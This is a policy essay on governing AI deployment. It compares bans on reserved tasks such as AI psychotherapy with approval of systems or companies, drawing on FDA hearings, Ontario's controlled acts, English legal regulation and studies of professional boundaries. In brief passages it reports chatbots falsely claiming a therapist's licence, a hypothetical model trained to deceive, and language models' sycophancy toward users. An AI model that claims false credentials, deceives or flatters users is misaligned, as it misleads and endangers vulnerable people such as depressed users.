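# Reserving Tasks or Licensing Systems: Two Ways to Govern AI Deployment

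## What a law can regulate: the task, the title, the system or the company

Laws on AI deployment govern what artificial intelligence (AI) may do once people start to use it. Lawmakers can regulate deployment in two main ways. They can bar AI from performing a reserved task, such as psychotherapy or the final denial of an insurance claim, or they can require permission for the AI system itself, whatever its users do with it. Legislatures have long reserved tasks for doctors, nurses and lawyers, while requiring permission for systems follows the model of drugs, aircraft and medical devices. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They object that the media call all of these bills "AI legislation", which blurs what each one targets.

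A law can regulate a task, a title, an AI system, or the company that makes the system, and its effects depend heavily on which of these it regulates.

### One patient, four rules

An adult with severe depression who has turned down every referral to a therapist might ask a general chatbot for help. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, asked its outside advisers to discuss a similar case (FDA, 2025). In that case, a patient with diagnosed major depressive disorder refuses therapy but agrees to try software, which a doctor prescribes. The software uses a large language model, the kind of AI that generates a chatbot's text, to mimic a human therapist's conversation. It is labeled as a treatment for the disorder in adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. The general chatbot has no prescription and no such label, though the conversation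 may be much the same.

A rule on the task would forbid the treatment. A *reserved task* is an activity that the law lets only authorised people perform, or forbids to AI. If psychotherapy is a reserved task, the chatbot's operator breaks the law once the exchange amounts to psychotherapy, whatever the product is called. That point is hard to identify. Sympathy and advice to ring a friend are not therapy, but a structured exercise in challenging the patient's bleakest beliefs probably is, and a conversation can move from sympathy to such an exercise in a few lines.

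The rule also disadvantages this patient, who has already refused the authorised people, because software of this kind can help. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a presentation by Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth on Therabot, which his team trained on therapy dialogue written by experts. In a randomised trial, its users showed strong improvements in symptoms of depression. However, that result covers one purpose-built system, and the team's earlier attempts, trained on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies.

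A rule on the title is narrower. A *protected title* is a name, such as "physician", that only licence holders may use, whatever tasks others may perform. The related offence of *holding out* means presenting oneself, or a product, as licensed or qualified. Under such a rule, the patient's conversation could continue unchanged as long as neither the product nor its advertising claimed a therapist's licence. At the FDA meeting, the researchers Agnew and Ong reported that many chatbots falsely claim to have one, and asked the agency to act against this. An inspector can look for such claims in advertisements and chat logs without defining therapy. But the rule does not prevent an honestly labelled chatbot from giving bad advice.

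Rules on the AI system usually start from *intended use*, the purpose a maker declares for a product. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) explains that US law treats an article as a medical device if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" or in their treatment, but excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection to disease. The prescription product falls inside the definition. A chatbot whose maker declares no medical purpose will generally fall outside it, and Ami Bhatt, who chaired the November meeting, opened it by excluding broadly available AI tools from the agenda. A legislature could go further and require *system approval*, which a developer must obtain for a whole model before releasing it. Examiners might then test the model's replies to suicidal users along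 with its other capabilities.

Finally, a law can regulate the company, either as the *developer* that makes a model or as the *deployer* that puts it to use in a product or service. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Company-level rules mostly bind large developers. California's SB 53, for example, lets the state attorney general sue a developer for up to $1 million if it fails to report safety incidents or to follow its own safety framework. Such a law would not change a conversation already under way, though it might change how the company prepares for future ones.

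### Nobody, only humans, or only licensed humans

Task rules come in three strengths, and the word "ban" covers all of them in public debate.

Some acts are illegal no matter who commits them. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all American states prohibit sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent. The victim's injury is the same whether a person with editing software or an automated service made the image, so such a law hardly needs to mention AI.

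A humans-only rule lets people perform a task but bars machines from performing it. Under a Tennessee bill, which Curl and Rozenshtein also describe, a developer who trained a language model to offer users emotional support, even in open-ended chat, would commit a felony. Anyone may provide emotional support without a licence, so the bill's restriction is not based on qualifications. City bans on police use of facial recognition are also humans-only rules, since an officer may still compare two photographs by eye.

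A rule that reserves a task for licensed humans excludes machines and most people. Psychotherapy is the leading example. Illinois, one of several states with laws on AI therapy, banned AI chatbots from doing work that human therapists already needed a licence to do.

Whether better AI weakens the case for these rules depends on why lawmakers excluded machines. It does if they excluded them because machines did the job badly, but not if they did so because a person ought to answer for the decision or because they think a patient should have human company. A licensing rule lets the legislature add new kinds of licence holder while keeping the task reserved. In principle, these could include an AI system with a *scoped licence*, which would permit that particular system to perform listed tasks under stated conditions. A licensing rule also requires deciding how much of the work a licensed person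 may hand to a machine before the machine is, in effect, the practitioner, a practical problem that a flat prohibition avoids.

### Why a general-purpose model strains product law

The FDA knows how to review a therapy device, but reviewing a general chatbot the same way is difficult. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to how engineers build the two kinds of system.

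To build task-specific AI, developers choose a task, collect examples with the right answers, such as loan applications and a record of who repaid, and train a system to reproduce those answers. They test it on data held back from training, comparing its output with the known outcomes. The test has a clear target because training already fixed the objective, and a bounded scope because the evaluator knows what sort of input the system will receive. Other evaluators can repeat the test with the same inputs and measures and get the same result. Much existing AI regulation, including mandatory audits and impact assessments, depends on these three properties.

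A *general-purpose model* can perform many tasks and is not built for any particular one. Its basic training consists of predicting missing words in very large amounts of text, an objective that is not tied to any occupation. Deployers who adapt the model, or users who type requests, choose the task later. Evaluators therefore use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions about reasoning, language or bias, but Wang and colleagues consider the link between benchmark scores and performance in a particular real job "often quite tenuous". Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can also change the model's behaviour after the test. Regulators who target the model anyway can base their rules only on what all its uses share, mainly its size and the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow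 in substance".

This objection applies even to capable models. A model could do well on every existing benchmark, and the regulator would still know little about how it behaves over three weeks of nightly conversations with one depressed user.

Two FDA examples mark the ends of the range. In December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc's diabetes app. Patients talk to a language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan that the patient's doctor defines. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FDA placed the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. The designers kept the language model out of the dose calculation, so a reviewer could check that task. Therapy can't be divided this way, because the conversation is the treatment.

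The FDA's depression scenario moves in the opposite direction. The hypothetical manufacturer starts with a prescription device, then wants to sell it over the counter to people with a diagnosis. Next it wants the device to diagnose and treat depression without a clinician, and then to cover several conditions related to sadness, for users who have been feeling sad but may have no disorder. A separate question considers extending the product to children and adolescents. With each step the declared purpose gives the reviewer less to test, and by the end the product is hard to distinguish from a general chatbot that people consult when they are sad.

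A product's declared purpose is also a poor guide to how people use it. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA's advisers about a grey area of products that companies market for other purposes but people use as mental-health tools. Thomas Hull, speaking for the maker of the consumer app Ash, argued that well-designed wellness products carry low risk and that existing rules suffice. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, thought the distinction between wellness tools and medical devices was flawed because a vulnerable user can go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman has the stronger argument for general chatbots, since a user's needs can change without any change to the maker's label.

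Steptoe observes that the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health, even though "therapy/companionship" came first in *Harvard Business Review*'s ranking of what people used generative AI for in 2025. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, published in September 2026 by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a generative-AI device called Unpacked that does substantial clinical work under a pilot scheme in which the FDA holds back from enforcement. The agency has not settled on a general approach, and in August it asked for public views on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Patients, providers and manufacturers sent in hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

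A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that certifying a general system in advance is practically impossible, because an examiner would have to foresee every task, context and tool, including tools not yet invented. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use, modelled on the rules for driving or practising medicine. The comparison with people is a good one, because people are general-purpose too. No medical board tests graduates on everything they might do in life. Instead, the law reserves certain acts and checks competence for those. Task rules come from this tradition, which never needed a declared purpose. The comparison is weaker on sanctions. A chatbot has no livelihood to lose with a licence, as a doctor does, and one model can hold a great many conversations at once, so any penalty has to fall on a company.

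### Use against system and company

Those who would regulate use argue that harm comes from what people do with a tool. The venture capital firm a16z compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but has no separate regime for making hammers. In this view, rules on model development burden small companies and do nothing for the victim of a fraud. Existing law also applies to new technology without amendment. A commentary in Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare but still governs AI tools because it protects patient data whatever the technology. Wang and colleagues add that fields such as copyright and biosecurity have their own doctrines and experts, and that a single AI regime might overlook those experts. They also warn that companies may evade rules aimed at a particular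 technology. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, and seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation to obtain commercially desirable traits, with risks that may be as great or greater.

Advocates of regulating systems or companies reply that some dangers exist before anyone has chosen a use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training gives it a tendency to deceive. A rule for users makes little sense in this case, because they will generally be unable to detect the tendency and may be its victims. The paper favors regulating large developers over individual models, because companies change more slowly and because some risks, such as the theft of a dangerous algorithm, are not features of any model. Its example threshold is $1 billion a year of spending on advanced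 AI research. The paper also disputes that rules on use are less burdensome. A Texas bill, HB 1709, defined a regulated "decision" so broadly that an employer who used a language model to help draft a job description might have had to submit an impact assessment to the state.

Both sides allow exceptions. Wang and colleagues accept technical rules as a last resort, where rules on conduct are impractical, the harm is severe and plausibly due to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Their main candidate is AI help with biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, from their proposal, and they allow that some use rules may be warranted. The dispute is about harms that fall between a biased claims system and a biological weapon, including harm to the depressed patient. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist,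 told the FDA's advisers that language models are prone to sycophancy, which means putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. The patient is harmed during a conversation, but the model had this tendency before the conversation began. A ban on AI therapy can prevent that conversation, but the model will have the same tendency in conversations that no statute would call therapy.

Whether task bans are a sound way to govern AI therefore depends on evidence about how they work in practice. That evidence should show whether lawmakers can define the task to include a structured exercise but not a kind remark, and whether the definition still works once vendors sell therapy as "wellness" and neighbouring professions challenge its limits. It should also show whether anyone can enforce a ban on a product that people use alone and at night, and what the ban misses, including patients who lose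 the chatbot and then talk to nobody.

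## How lawmakers define a reserved task

To reserve a task, a legislature must define it, and the definition may forbid harmless acts or miss harmful ones. A law on therapy, for example, might cover a friend's sympathy, or it might let a company escape by calling its product a coach. Wording that reduces one error tends to increase the other, so lawmakers largely have to choose which to tolerate.

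Doctors, therapists and lawyers already work under three kinds of definition. American states commonly define all of a profession's work and then make exceptions. Ontario, Canada, reserves a few risky health procedures and leaves other care open to anyone. England and Wales have a similar short list for legal work, but Parliament took it from older statutes.

### The broad monopoly

New York's Education Law defines the practice of medicine as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing" for any human "disease, pain, injury, deformity or physical condition". Taken literally, this covers a father who bandages a cut knee and an office worker who thinks a colleague's cough sounds like bronchitis. The statute makes exceptions, including for emergency help and a church's religious practices, and separate articles license nurses, dentists and others to do parts of the same work.

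Texas treats law in the same way. Its Government Code defines legal practice to include "the rendering of any service requiring the use of legal skill or knowledge", and lets courts recognise other kinds. In 1999 a federal court applied the statute to Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped customers write wills and contracts. Within months, the legislature exempted books, forms and software that clearly state they are not a substitute for a lawyer's advice.

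If lawmakers define a reserved task so broadly that anything new is forbidden until someone exempts it, the law will rarely miss a harmful act, even one involving a product they did not foresee. But it will also forbid so many harmless acts that no prosecutor would pursue them all. What is forbidden in practice then depends on whom officials choose to pursue, which nobody can learn from the statute.

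Ontario governed medicine in much this way until the 1990s. Alan Schwartz, who led the province's review of its health profession laws, described how this worked to a committee of legislators in September 1991 (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991, and companion legislation*, 1991, hearing transcript). Only a licensed physician could lawfully practise medicine, he said, then asked: "Now what the hell does that mean? Medicine is not defined." The precedent people always cited, from about 1905 as he remembered it, amounted to a ruling that medicine is whatever doctors do. Nobody applied the monopoly strictly, because that would have halted a good deal of ordinary care.

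### Ontario's list of controlled acts

Schwartz's review began in 1983 and took almost six years. Seventy-five groups asked Ontario to regulate them. He concluded that the province had granted "unnecessarily wide and ill-defined monopolies", which brought their holders money and status but were hard to justify to the public. He wanted to reserve an act only on overwhelming evidence that the public needed the restriction, and otherwise to let patients choose their own caregivers and hospitals use their staff as efficiently as they could. His report included draft statutes for 24 professions, according to a newsletter from the College of Psychologists and Behaviour Analysts of Ontario (1989).

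Ontario's *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991* prohibits anyone from performing a *controlled act* while providing health care to an individual unless their profession's own statute authorises them or an authorised professional has delegated the act to them. The original list had 13 entries, including setting a broken bone, giving an injection, delivering a baby and putting a finger or instrument beyond the larynx. It describes surgery as a procedure on tissue "below the dermis" and spinal manipulation as a fast thrust that moves the joints past their usual range. An observer who knew some anatomy could tell whether most of these acts had taken place, without asking about the person's intentions or job title.

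Each profession also has a scope statement, which describes its work in general terms but does not stop others from doing that work. Several professions can be authorized to perform the same controlled act. For example, nurses and physicians may both perform procedures below the dermis. Massage is not a controlled act, so anyone may offer it, but only members of the profession may use its title.

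The Act makes exceptions for harmless acts that the list would otherwise forbid, covering first aid, work by supervised students, treatment by prayer, and help with routine activities of living. A parent may tell a child that she has a cold, which would otherwise count as communicating a diagnosis. The Act does not apply at all to Indigenous healers and midwives who serve Indigenous people. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 107/96* (1996) adds further exemptions. The short list evidently needs frequent adjustment, since the province has amended this regulation more than 25 times since 2002, with over half of those amendments made since the start of 2020.

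The first entry on the Act's list is diagnosis, which means telling people which disease or disorder is causing their symptoms when they can be expected to rely on the answer. Speech-language pathologists and audiologists feared that this would stop them from telling patients what they had found. Schwartz replied that they assessed and treated symptoms, whereas a diagnosis identifies the root cause, and he trusted the courts to see the difference. He advised against defining "assessment" in the Act. A coalition speaking for unregulated practitioners had once proposed to define assessment and let anyone do it, but by August 1991 it had rejected its own idea as tinkering, as another transcript from the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (1991) shows.

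The distinction between diagnosis and assessment is unclear, but a reader with a transcript can usually find the sentence in dispute. If a chatbot tells a user that angina is causing their chest pain, that statement is the kind the Act describes, regardless of whom the law would hold responsible for it.

The obvious weakness of a list is that it can leave out tasks that should be reserved. Schwartz was certain that his list was imperfect, and he had designed a backup, known as the harm clause. It bars anyone except a regulated professional, working within that profession's scope, from treating or advising people about their health where serious physical harm is foreseeable. The clause was missing from the bill when he testified, and he urged the committee to restore it. He warned that practitioners would lobby against it, while no member of the public would ever come forward to say that it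 had protected them. He also thought that legislators could easily repeal the clause if it did damage, but would probably not think of adding it until after a tragedy.

Tony Martin, a legislator from northern Ontario, worried that a vague clause about harm might lead volunteers in churches and community groups to stop helping people with mental health problems. Schwartz doubted that any court would apply the clause to them, but he suggested adding words to reassure them. The Act as passed contains the clause but exempts counselling about "emotional, social, educational or spiritual matters". The exemption protected the volunteers, but because psychotherapy was not on the list, it also allowed an untrained person to treat severe depression by conversation without breaking the Act.

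### Psychotherapy, element by element

Ontario's legislators tried to close this gap in 2007, when they made psychotherapy the fourteenth controlled act. An advisory council had recommended regulating the profession the year before, according to CMHO's *Adapting to the Regulation of Psychotherapy in Ontario*, a toolkit for children's mental health agencies. A session is a controlled act only if it has all five elements of the definition. Five of the province's professional regulators, known as colleges, explain each element in a joint guide, the College of Occupational Therapists of Ontario's *Understanding When Psychotherapy is a Controlled Act* (2016).

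The practitioner must be *treating* the client, which the colleges take to mean responding to an assessed need or a diagnosis. A general chatbot might not meet this requirement, unless its questions about sleep, appetite and mood count as an assessment.

The treatment must use a *psychotherapy technique*, one based on a recognised theory or on empirical evidence. This element excludes very little. The College of Registered Psychotherapists of Ontario (CRPO), which regulates psychotherapists, gives dozens of examples in *Understanding the Controlled Act of Psychotherapy*, from cognitive behaviour therapy and Jungian analysis to play therapy and neuro-linguistic programming. A language model can, on request, produce a structured exercise in challenging bleak beliefs, which comes from cognitive behaviour therapy.

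The practitioner must deliver the technique through a *therapeutic relationship*, which the colleges describe as a strong alliance with clear professional boundaries that is integral to the treatment. Whether a person can have such a relationship with software is debatable. A company that advertised its chatbot as a trusted companion would have trouble denying that the relationship exists, while one that sold self-help exercises could plausibly deny it.

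The client must have a *serious disorder* of "thought, cognition, mood, emotional regulation, perception or memory". The colleges describe a serious disorder of mood as prominent and persistent highs or lows, such as a loss of interest in almost everything. The disorder must also be one that *may seriously impair* the client's judgment, insight, behaviour, communication or social functioning. Trouble at work or in relationships can be enough. If medication is hiding the symptoms, the practitioner must consider how impaired the client might be without it.

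The severely depressed patient who has refused every therapist would meet both tests about the client. Another user, unhappy after a divorce but otherwise well, might receive the same exercise in the same words and meet neither test, so only the first case would involve a controlled act. A human therapist can distinguish the two clients by assessing them, but a chatbot's operator often knows only what the user has chosen to type.

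The definition therefore covers much less than psychotherapy as a whole. CRPO's *Standard 1.4* presents it alongside the profession's scope statement, which extends to "cognitive, emotional or behavioural disturbances" and requires neither a serious disorder nor serious impairment. Anyone may provide psychotherapy outside the controlled act. The College of Occupational Therapists of Ontario, which regulates occupational therapists, raised this point in its 2017 *Submission to the Health Professions Regulatory Advisory Council*. It argued for protecting the title "psychotherapist" so that clients could at least tell who had trained and who answered to a regulator.

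The province took ten years to bring the definition into force. CRPO opened in April 2015, but the government held back the controlled act, so unregistered people could keep treating serious disorders. The government proclaimed it at the end of December 2017, just before the provision would have expired, according to the law blog post *The Ontario Government Has Proclaimed the Controlled Act of Psychotherapy*. Practitioners then had two years to register or change their work. A first offence could bring a fine of up to $25,000, a year in prison, or both, so they had good reason to want to know whether the definition covered their work.

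Practitioners had difficulty finding out whether they needed a licence. According to the same post, CRPO held that it could judge whether a practice included the controlled act only by reviewing a full application for membership. The minister had asked the advisory council for a clearer explanation in the summer of 2017, but the public did not see the result until March 2018. That month, CRPO was still consulting on its own draft documents, with an April deadline, according to the College of Occupational Therapists of Ontario's *College of Registered Psychotherapists (CRPO) Survey on Draft Documents* (2018). CRPO now offers an online self-assessment tool.

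In its 2017 submission, the College of Occupational Therapists of Ontario saw no need to change the joint guide, because properly trained professionals can recognise a serious disorder. That reasoning is fair for licence holders, but it offers little help to an unlicensed counsellor or a software company trying to stay outside the definition.

The advisory council's guide also shows how a definition can exempt bad practice from the law. *Further Clarity on the Meaning of the Controlled Act of Psychotherapy*, another law blog post, summarises what the council thought a therapeutic relationship must include. Among other things, the client must give informed consent, and the provider must draw up a treatment plan, carry it out and re-evaluate it. These are marks of good therapy, but the definition also makes them conditions for the law to apply. On a literal reading, a provider who never asks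 for consent and has no plan is therefore not performing the controlled act. Most general chatbots work this way. A court might well reject that reading, but the council's own list of exclusions covers interactions without a defined treatment plan.

Other exclusions would also suit a maker of wellness software. The council excluded coaching, motivational interviewing and psychological education from the controlled act. CRPO's list adds single-session counselling, crisis intervention, advice on coping and teaching emotion regulation. Ontario had good reason not to restrict these activities, since friends, teachers and clergy do most of them every day. But a product could offer nearly all of them to a very ill person every night, and its maker could still argue that it never provided therapy.

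The council noted in its guide that psychotherapy is the only one of the 14 controlled acts that the law defines by a narrative instead of an observable procedure. The occupational therapists' regulator similarly called the other 13 discrete tasks and psychotherapy "an approach or modality". An investigator can prove that someone gave an injection with evidence of one moment, but proving psychotherapy requires evidence of the conversation's purpose, the theory behind it, the relationship that developed over several sessions and the client's mental state.

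This difficulty can arise with any reserved task that consists of conversation, but some such tasks avoid it. A legislature can define a conversational task sharply when the danger lies in a particular statement, such as a named disease, a drug dose or a false claim to hold a licence. One sentence can be enough to complete a diagnosis, for example. In therapy, both the danger and the benefit depend on how the exchange develops, so no single message settles whether therapy took place. Chat logs would give an investigator a better record than most human therapy leaves, but they would not show whether the user's disorder was serious. Legislators who bar AI from therapy face this problem whichever verb they use to define the ban.

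### The English list

England and Wales reserve six legal activities, listed in *Reserved legal activities* by the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of the legal professions. Only authorised or exempt people may speak for others in court, conduct litigation, prepare certain documents about land or court proceedings, prepare probate papers, act as a notary or administer oaths. It is a crime to carry on one of these activities without entitlement or to pretend to be a barrister. All other legal work is open to anyone, so an untrained person or a company with a chatbot may charge for advice on a divorce, a dismissal or a tax dispute.

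Earlier legislation already regulated all six reserved activities, according to the official notes to the *Legal Services Act 2007*. Parliament did not choose them by asking which legal work is most dangerous. The Act's definitions also depend on earlier practice and law. Notarial activities are whatever notaries "customarily carried on" immediately before the new rules took effect, and the right to address a court is not reserved in proceedings where no restriction existed at that time. To find the limits of the list today, a lawyer may have to research what the law restricted before 2010.

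The list produces odd results. The Act reserves preparing the papers to obtain probate, the court's authority to deal with a dead person's estate, but not writing the will, because it expressly leaves wills out of the documents it covers. Yet mistakes in a will often go unnoticed until the one person who could correct them has died.

Stephen Mayson, an honorary professor of law at University College London, spent two years reviewing this system independently of the government. In his 2019 interim report, he called the reserved activities "anachronistic" and doubted that they included everything that ought to be regulated, according to Legal Futures' *Regulate all legal services but at different levels*. New Law Journal's *Reform justified, regulatory review finds* (2019) reports that he found a better case for reserving court advocacy and litigation than for reserving probate work.

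He published his final report in June 2020, after consulting more than 340 parties (New Law Journal, *Mayson review calls for single regulator*, 2020). Lawyers had "consistently estimated" that only about 20% of their work, on average, fell within the reserved activities, although the share is higher for most barristers. According to Legal Futures' *Mayson calls for single regulator of all legal services*, this troubled him because a qualified lawyer has to meet the full set of professional rules for all of their work, including the roughly 80% that anyone may do. An unqualified competitor doing the same work does not have to meet any of them, and clients generally do not know the difference.

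The list therefore misses harmful acts, such as bad advice from an unregulated adviser, which leaves the client with little protection. It also puts heavy burdens on low-risk work through the rules on lawyers. New providers told Mayson that the almost binary choice between full regulation and none was discouraging them from investing in technology.

Mayson proposed to replace the list with a single regulator and a graded set of duties. Every provider of legal services would register, follow a code of conduct, carry insurance and answer to an ombudsman. Providers of intermediate-risk work would have further duties, such as following rules on holding clients' money. Only work of high risk or high public importance would need authorisation in advance. The scheme would also cover legal technology, with an appropriate person registered as its provider. This would settle who is responsible when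 software does the work, which a list of acts leaves open.

A defender of the short list can reply that it is cheap and clear and keeps services available. The argument about cost and access is strong, and Mayson's own evidence supports it. In a survey of almost 30,000 adults, 60% had faced a legal problem in the previous four years. About a third of those people got no help, and fewer than a third used a regulated lawyer. Mayson accepted that consumers would ultimately pay for wider regulation. Registration and insurance could drive out cheap advisers whose clients would have no other help, and chatbots may soon be the most common advisers of that kind. The government had indicated that it had no plans to review the Act.

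The list is arguably unclear. Gould argues in *What's reserved?* that reserved legal activities are becoming harder to define, and that each of the six has its own problems. The outcome of the Mazur litigation, over what work unauthorised staff in a law firm may do on a case, depended on what "conduct of litigation" means. A short list leaves fewer boundaries to dispute, but lawyers will still contest each one.

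### Titles, and the missing comparison

Some countries rely much less on defining tasks. In 2010 Australia replaced varying state laws, many of which restricted both practices and titles, with a national scheme for health professionals that depends mainly on protected titles. Its professional boards set standards and the outer limits of practice but do not publish detailed lists of reserved acts. The United Kingdom has ten regulators of health and care professionals and no agreed definition of scope of practice. One regulator, which covers 15 professions, tells its members to judge the limits of their own practice, but the dental regulator lists tasks and states, for example, that hygienists do not extract teeth. American states define scopes of practice strictly but differently, so the work a nurse may lawfully do can change at a state border even though nurses train to national standards.

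A system based on titles forbids few harmless acts. It can still protect patients, because registered professionals must know the limits of their competence and can lose their registration if they exceed them. This protection is harder to apply to AI, because a chatbot's maker has a commercial reason to judge its competence generously. Governments that trust professionals to set their own limits may therefore still have to define the reserved task for AI.

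No study shows which approach keeps patients safest. Almost three decades after Schwartz promised legislators "the most progressive regulatory system in the world", Waddell and Moat (2019) searched for evidence in *Examining the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Ontario's Health Workforce Regulatory System*. They found 13 reviews and 11 primary studies on some aspect of the question, but none compared controlled acts with the main alternatives, such as regulation by competence or by risk. Ontario relied almost entirely on controlled acts and defined scopes, while Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom did not. The ten experts Waddell and Moat interviewed suggested that Ontario move towards judging competence instead, partly because every change to the list of controlled acts requires a slow amendment, but nobody had tested that idea.

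## How professional boundaries are fought over, and what happened when they moved

Economists have measured what happens when a single professional boundary moves, but nobody has compared whole systems of regulation. In the United States, state legislatures usually move these boundaries, after lobbying from both the profession that is allowed to do a task and the profession that wants to do it. Between changes to the law, a licensing board interprets it, and members of the established profession often control the board.

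Established professions have a financial interest in where the boundaries are drawn, and sometimes they are also right about safety. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) recounts how the Flexner Report of 1910 called for scientific medical training and the exclusion of rival practitioners. More than half of America's medical schools then closed or merged, and doctors are now the most common profession in the top 1% of incomes. But the paper also cites two studies which found that licensing midwives in the early twentieth century reduced the deaths of mothers and infants. A profession's objection to a new competitor is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about whether the competitor is dangerous.

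### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth with peroxide in the 1990s. From about 2003, salons, spas and mall kiosks offered much the same treatment for less. The state's Dental Practice Act reserves dentistry for licence holders, and its definition covers anyone who "removes stains, accretions or deposits from the human teeth", according to *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*, Rosch's 2011 opinion for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. That plainly covers scraping off tartar, but a lawyer could argue either side about peroxide, because it whitens teeth through a chemical reaction and the Act does not mention whitening.

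The State Board of Dental Examiners chose the wider reading. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists, and the other two were a hygienist and a consumer. Of the ten people who served on the board in the relevant years, eight had earned substantial fees from whitening, according to the Supreme Court's later opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. Almost all the complaints that reached the board came from dentists, and many mentioned the newcomers' low prices while few mentioned harm to a customer. The board's chief operations officer spoke of "going forth to do battle", and a dentist member ran the investigation without the hygienist or the consumer taking part.

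From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters to 29 whitening businesses and manufacturers, telling them to stop practising dentistry. Some letters carried the heading "Notice and Order to Cease and Desist", although the board had no power to give such an order. It could only sue in a state court or refer the matter to a prosecutor. In 2007 it began sending letters in response to complaints without investigating them first. It also persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn salons, and wrote to eleven mall operators, some of whom cancelled leases or refused new ones.

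After the letters went out, non-dentists stopped offering teeth whitening in the state, though no court had ruled that whitening was dentistry. Sending letters avoided both a lawsuit, which would have put that question to a judge, and a formal regulation, which would have needed approval from a separate state commission. The letters worked partly because some recipients believed they had the force of law.

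The FTC brought a case in 2010 and found that the board had illegally excluded competitors. It rejected the board's safety argument, citing "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists is safe. The board's main defence was that it was a state agency and that federal competition law does not apply to the states. In February 2015 the Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune only if the state has clearly adopted the policy of restricting competition and actively supervises how the board carries it out. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, have power to veto or change it, and not compete in the same market. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that professionals can confuse their own interests with the public's without noticing, and he did not accuse the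 dentists of bad faith.

In dissent, Justice Alito warned of far-reaching effects, AP's *unfair to limit teeth bleaching providers* reported. The North Carolina State Bar had told the court that a ruling for the FTC could weaken state bars' power over the unlicensed practice of law, according to ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board*.

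Legislatures are still as free as before to reserve tasks for a profession. North Carolina's could have reserved whitening for dentists with a one-sentence statute, with or without evidence. By the same reasoning, a state may bar chatbots from therapy by statute without breaching competition law, but a board of practising therapists would need real state supervision if it threatened chatbot companies under a vague definition. Those companies would also be harder to intimidate than the mall kiosk owners who offered whitening.

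### What happened when nurses took on doctors' work

A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with an advanced degree. In the United States, nurse practitioners train for about half as long as doctors and earn about half as much. Some states let them diagnose and prescribe independently, while others require a doctor's oversight. As of 2021, about half the states had not granted them full independence. Economists can estimate the effects of these rules by using the differences between states and the dates on which states changed them.

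*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) examined how rules on nurse practitioners affected wages, working hours, prices and quality. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and doctors earned less, which suggests that nurse practitioners were replacing doctors for some work. Insurance claims showed that stricter rules raised the price of a well-child visit, a routine check-up, by 3% to 16%. The study found no sign that the rules affected quality, which the 2014 working paper measured by infant deaths and the cost of malpractice insurance. Both measures are blunt, because an error at a check-up seldom kills a child and most errors never lead to the lawsuits that drive insurance premiums. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that restrictions make routine care more expensive than that removing them is safe.

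*Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered* (Alexander and Schnell, 2017) examines access to care using changes between 1990 and 2014 in whether nurse practitioners could prescribe without a doctor's oversight. After states granted this power, people reported better mental health, and fewer died from causes related to mental health, including suicide. The improvements were concentrated in areas with too few doctors and among people who have trouble seeing one. Many of these patients would probably have gone untreated without a nurse practitioner.

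Chan and Chen compared the two professions when both are available. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the country's largest integrated health system, let nurse practitioners treat patients without supervision, regardless of state law. Chan and Chen studied 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 of its emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020.

Departments were giving nurse practitioners younger patients with fewer illnesses, which biases a simple comparison with doctors in their favour. In that comparison, nurse practitioners' patients stayed for an average of 120 minutes, against 175 for doctors' patients, and 0.8% had a preventable hospital stay within the next 30 days, against 1.4%.

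Chan and Chen therefore used the staff rosters to separate the effect of the practitioner from the effect of the patient. The method has three steps:

1. They compared patients who came to the same department at similar times of the year, week and day, but on days with different numbers of nurse practitioners on duty. Departments set rosters months ahead, so the patients on these days were much alike.
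2. They measured how the roster changed who treated the patient. One more nurse practitioner on duty raised the chance of seeing one by 18.6%.
3. They divided the difference in patients' results between such days by the difference in the share whom nurse practitioners treated. The answer is the effect of seeing a nurse practitioner, for patients whom the roster could have sent either way.

This method, called an instrumental-variables design, gave the opposite result from the simple comparison. Nurse practitioners kept patients 11% longer, or about 18 minutes, and their care cost 7% more, or $66 a visit. Preventable hospital stays rose by 0.25 percentage points, a fifth of the average rate. Chan and Chen detected no difference in deaths within 30 days, though their estimate was imprecise.

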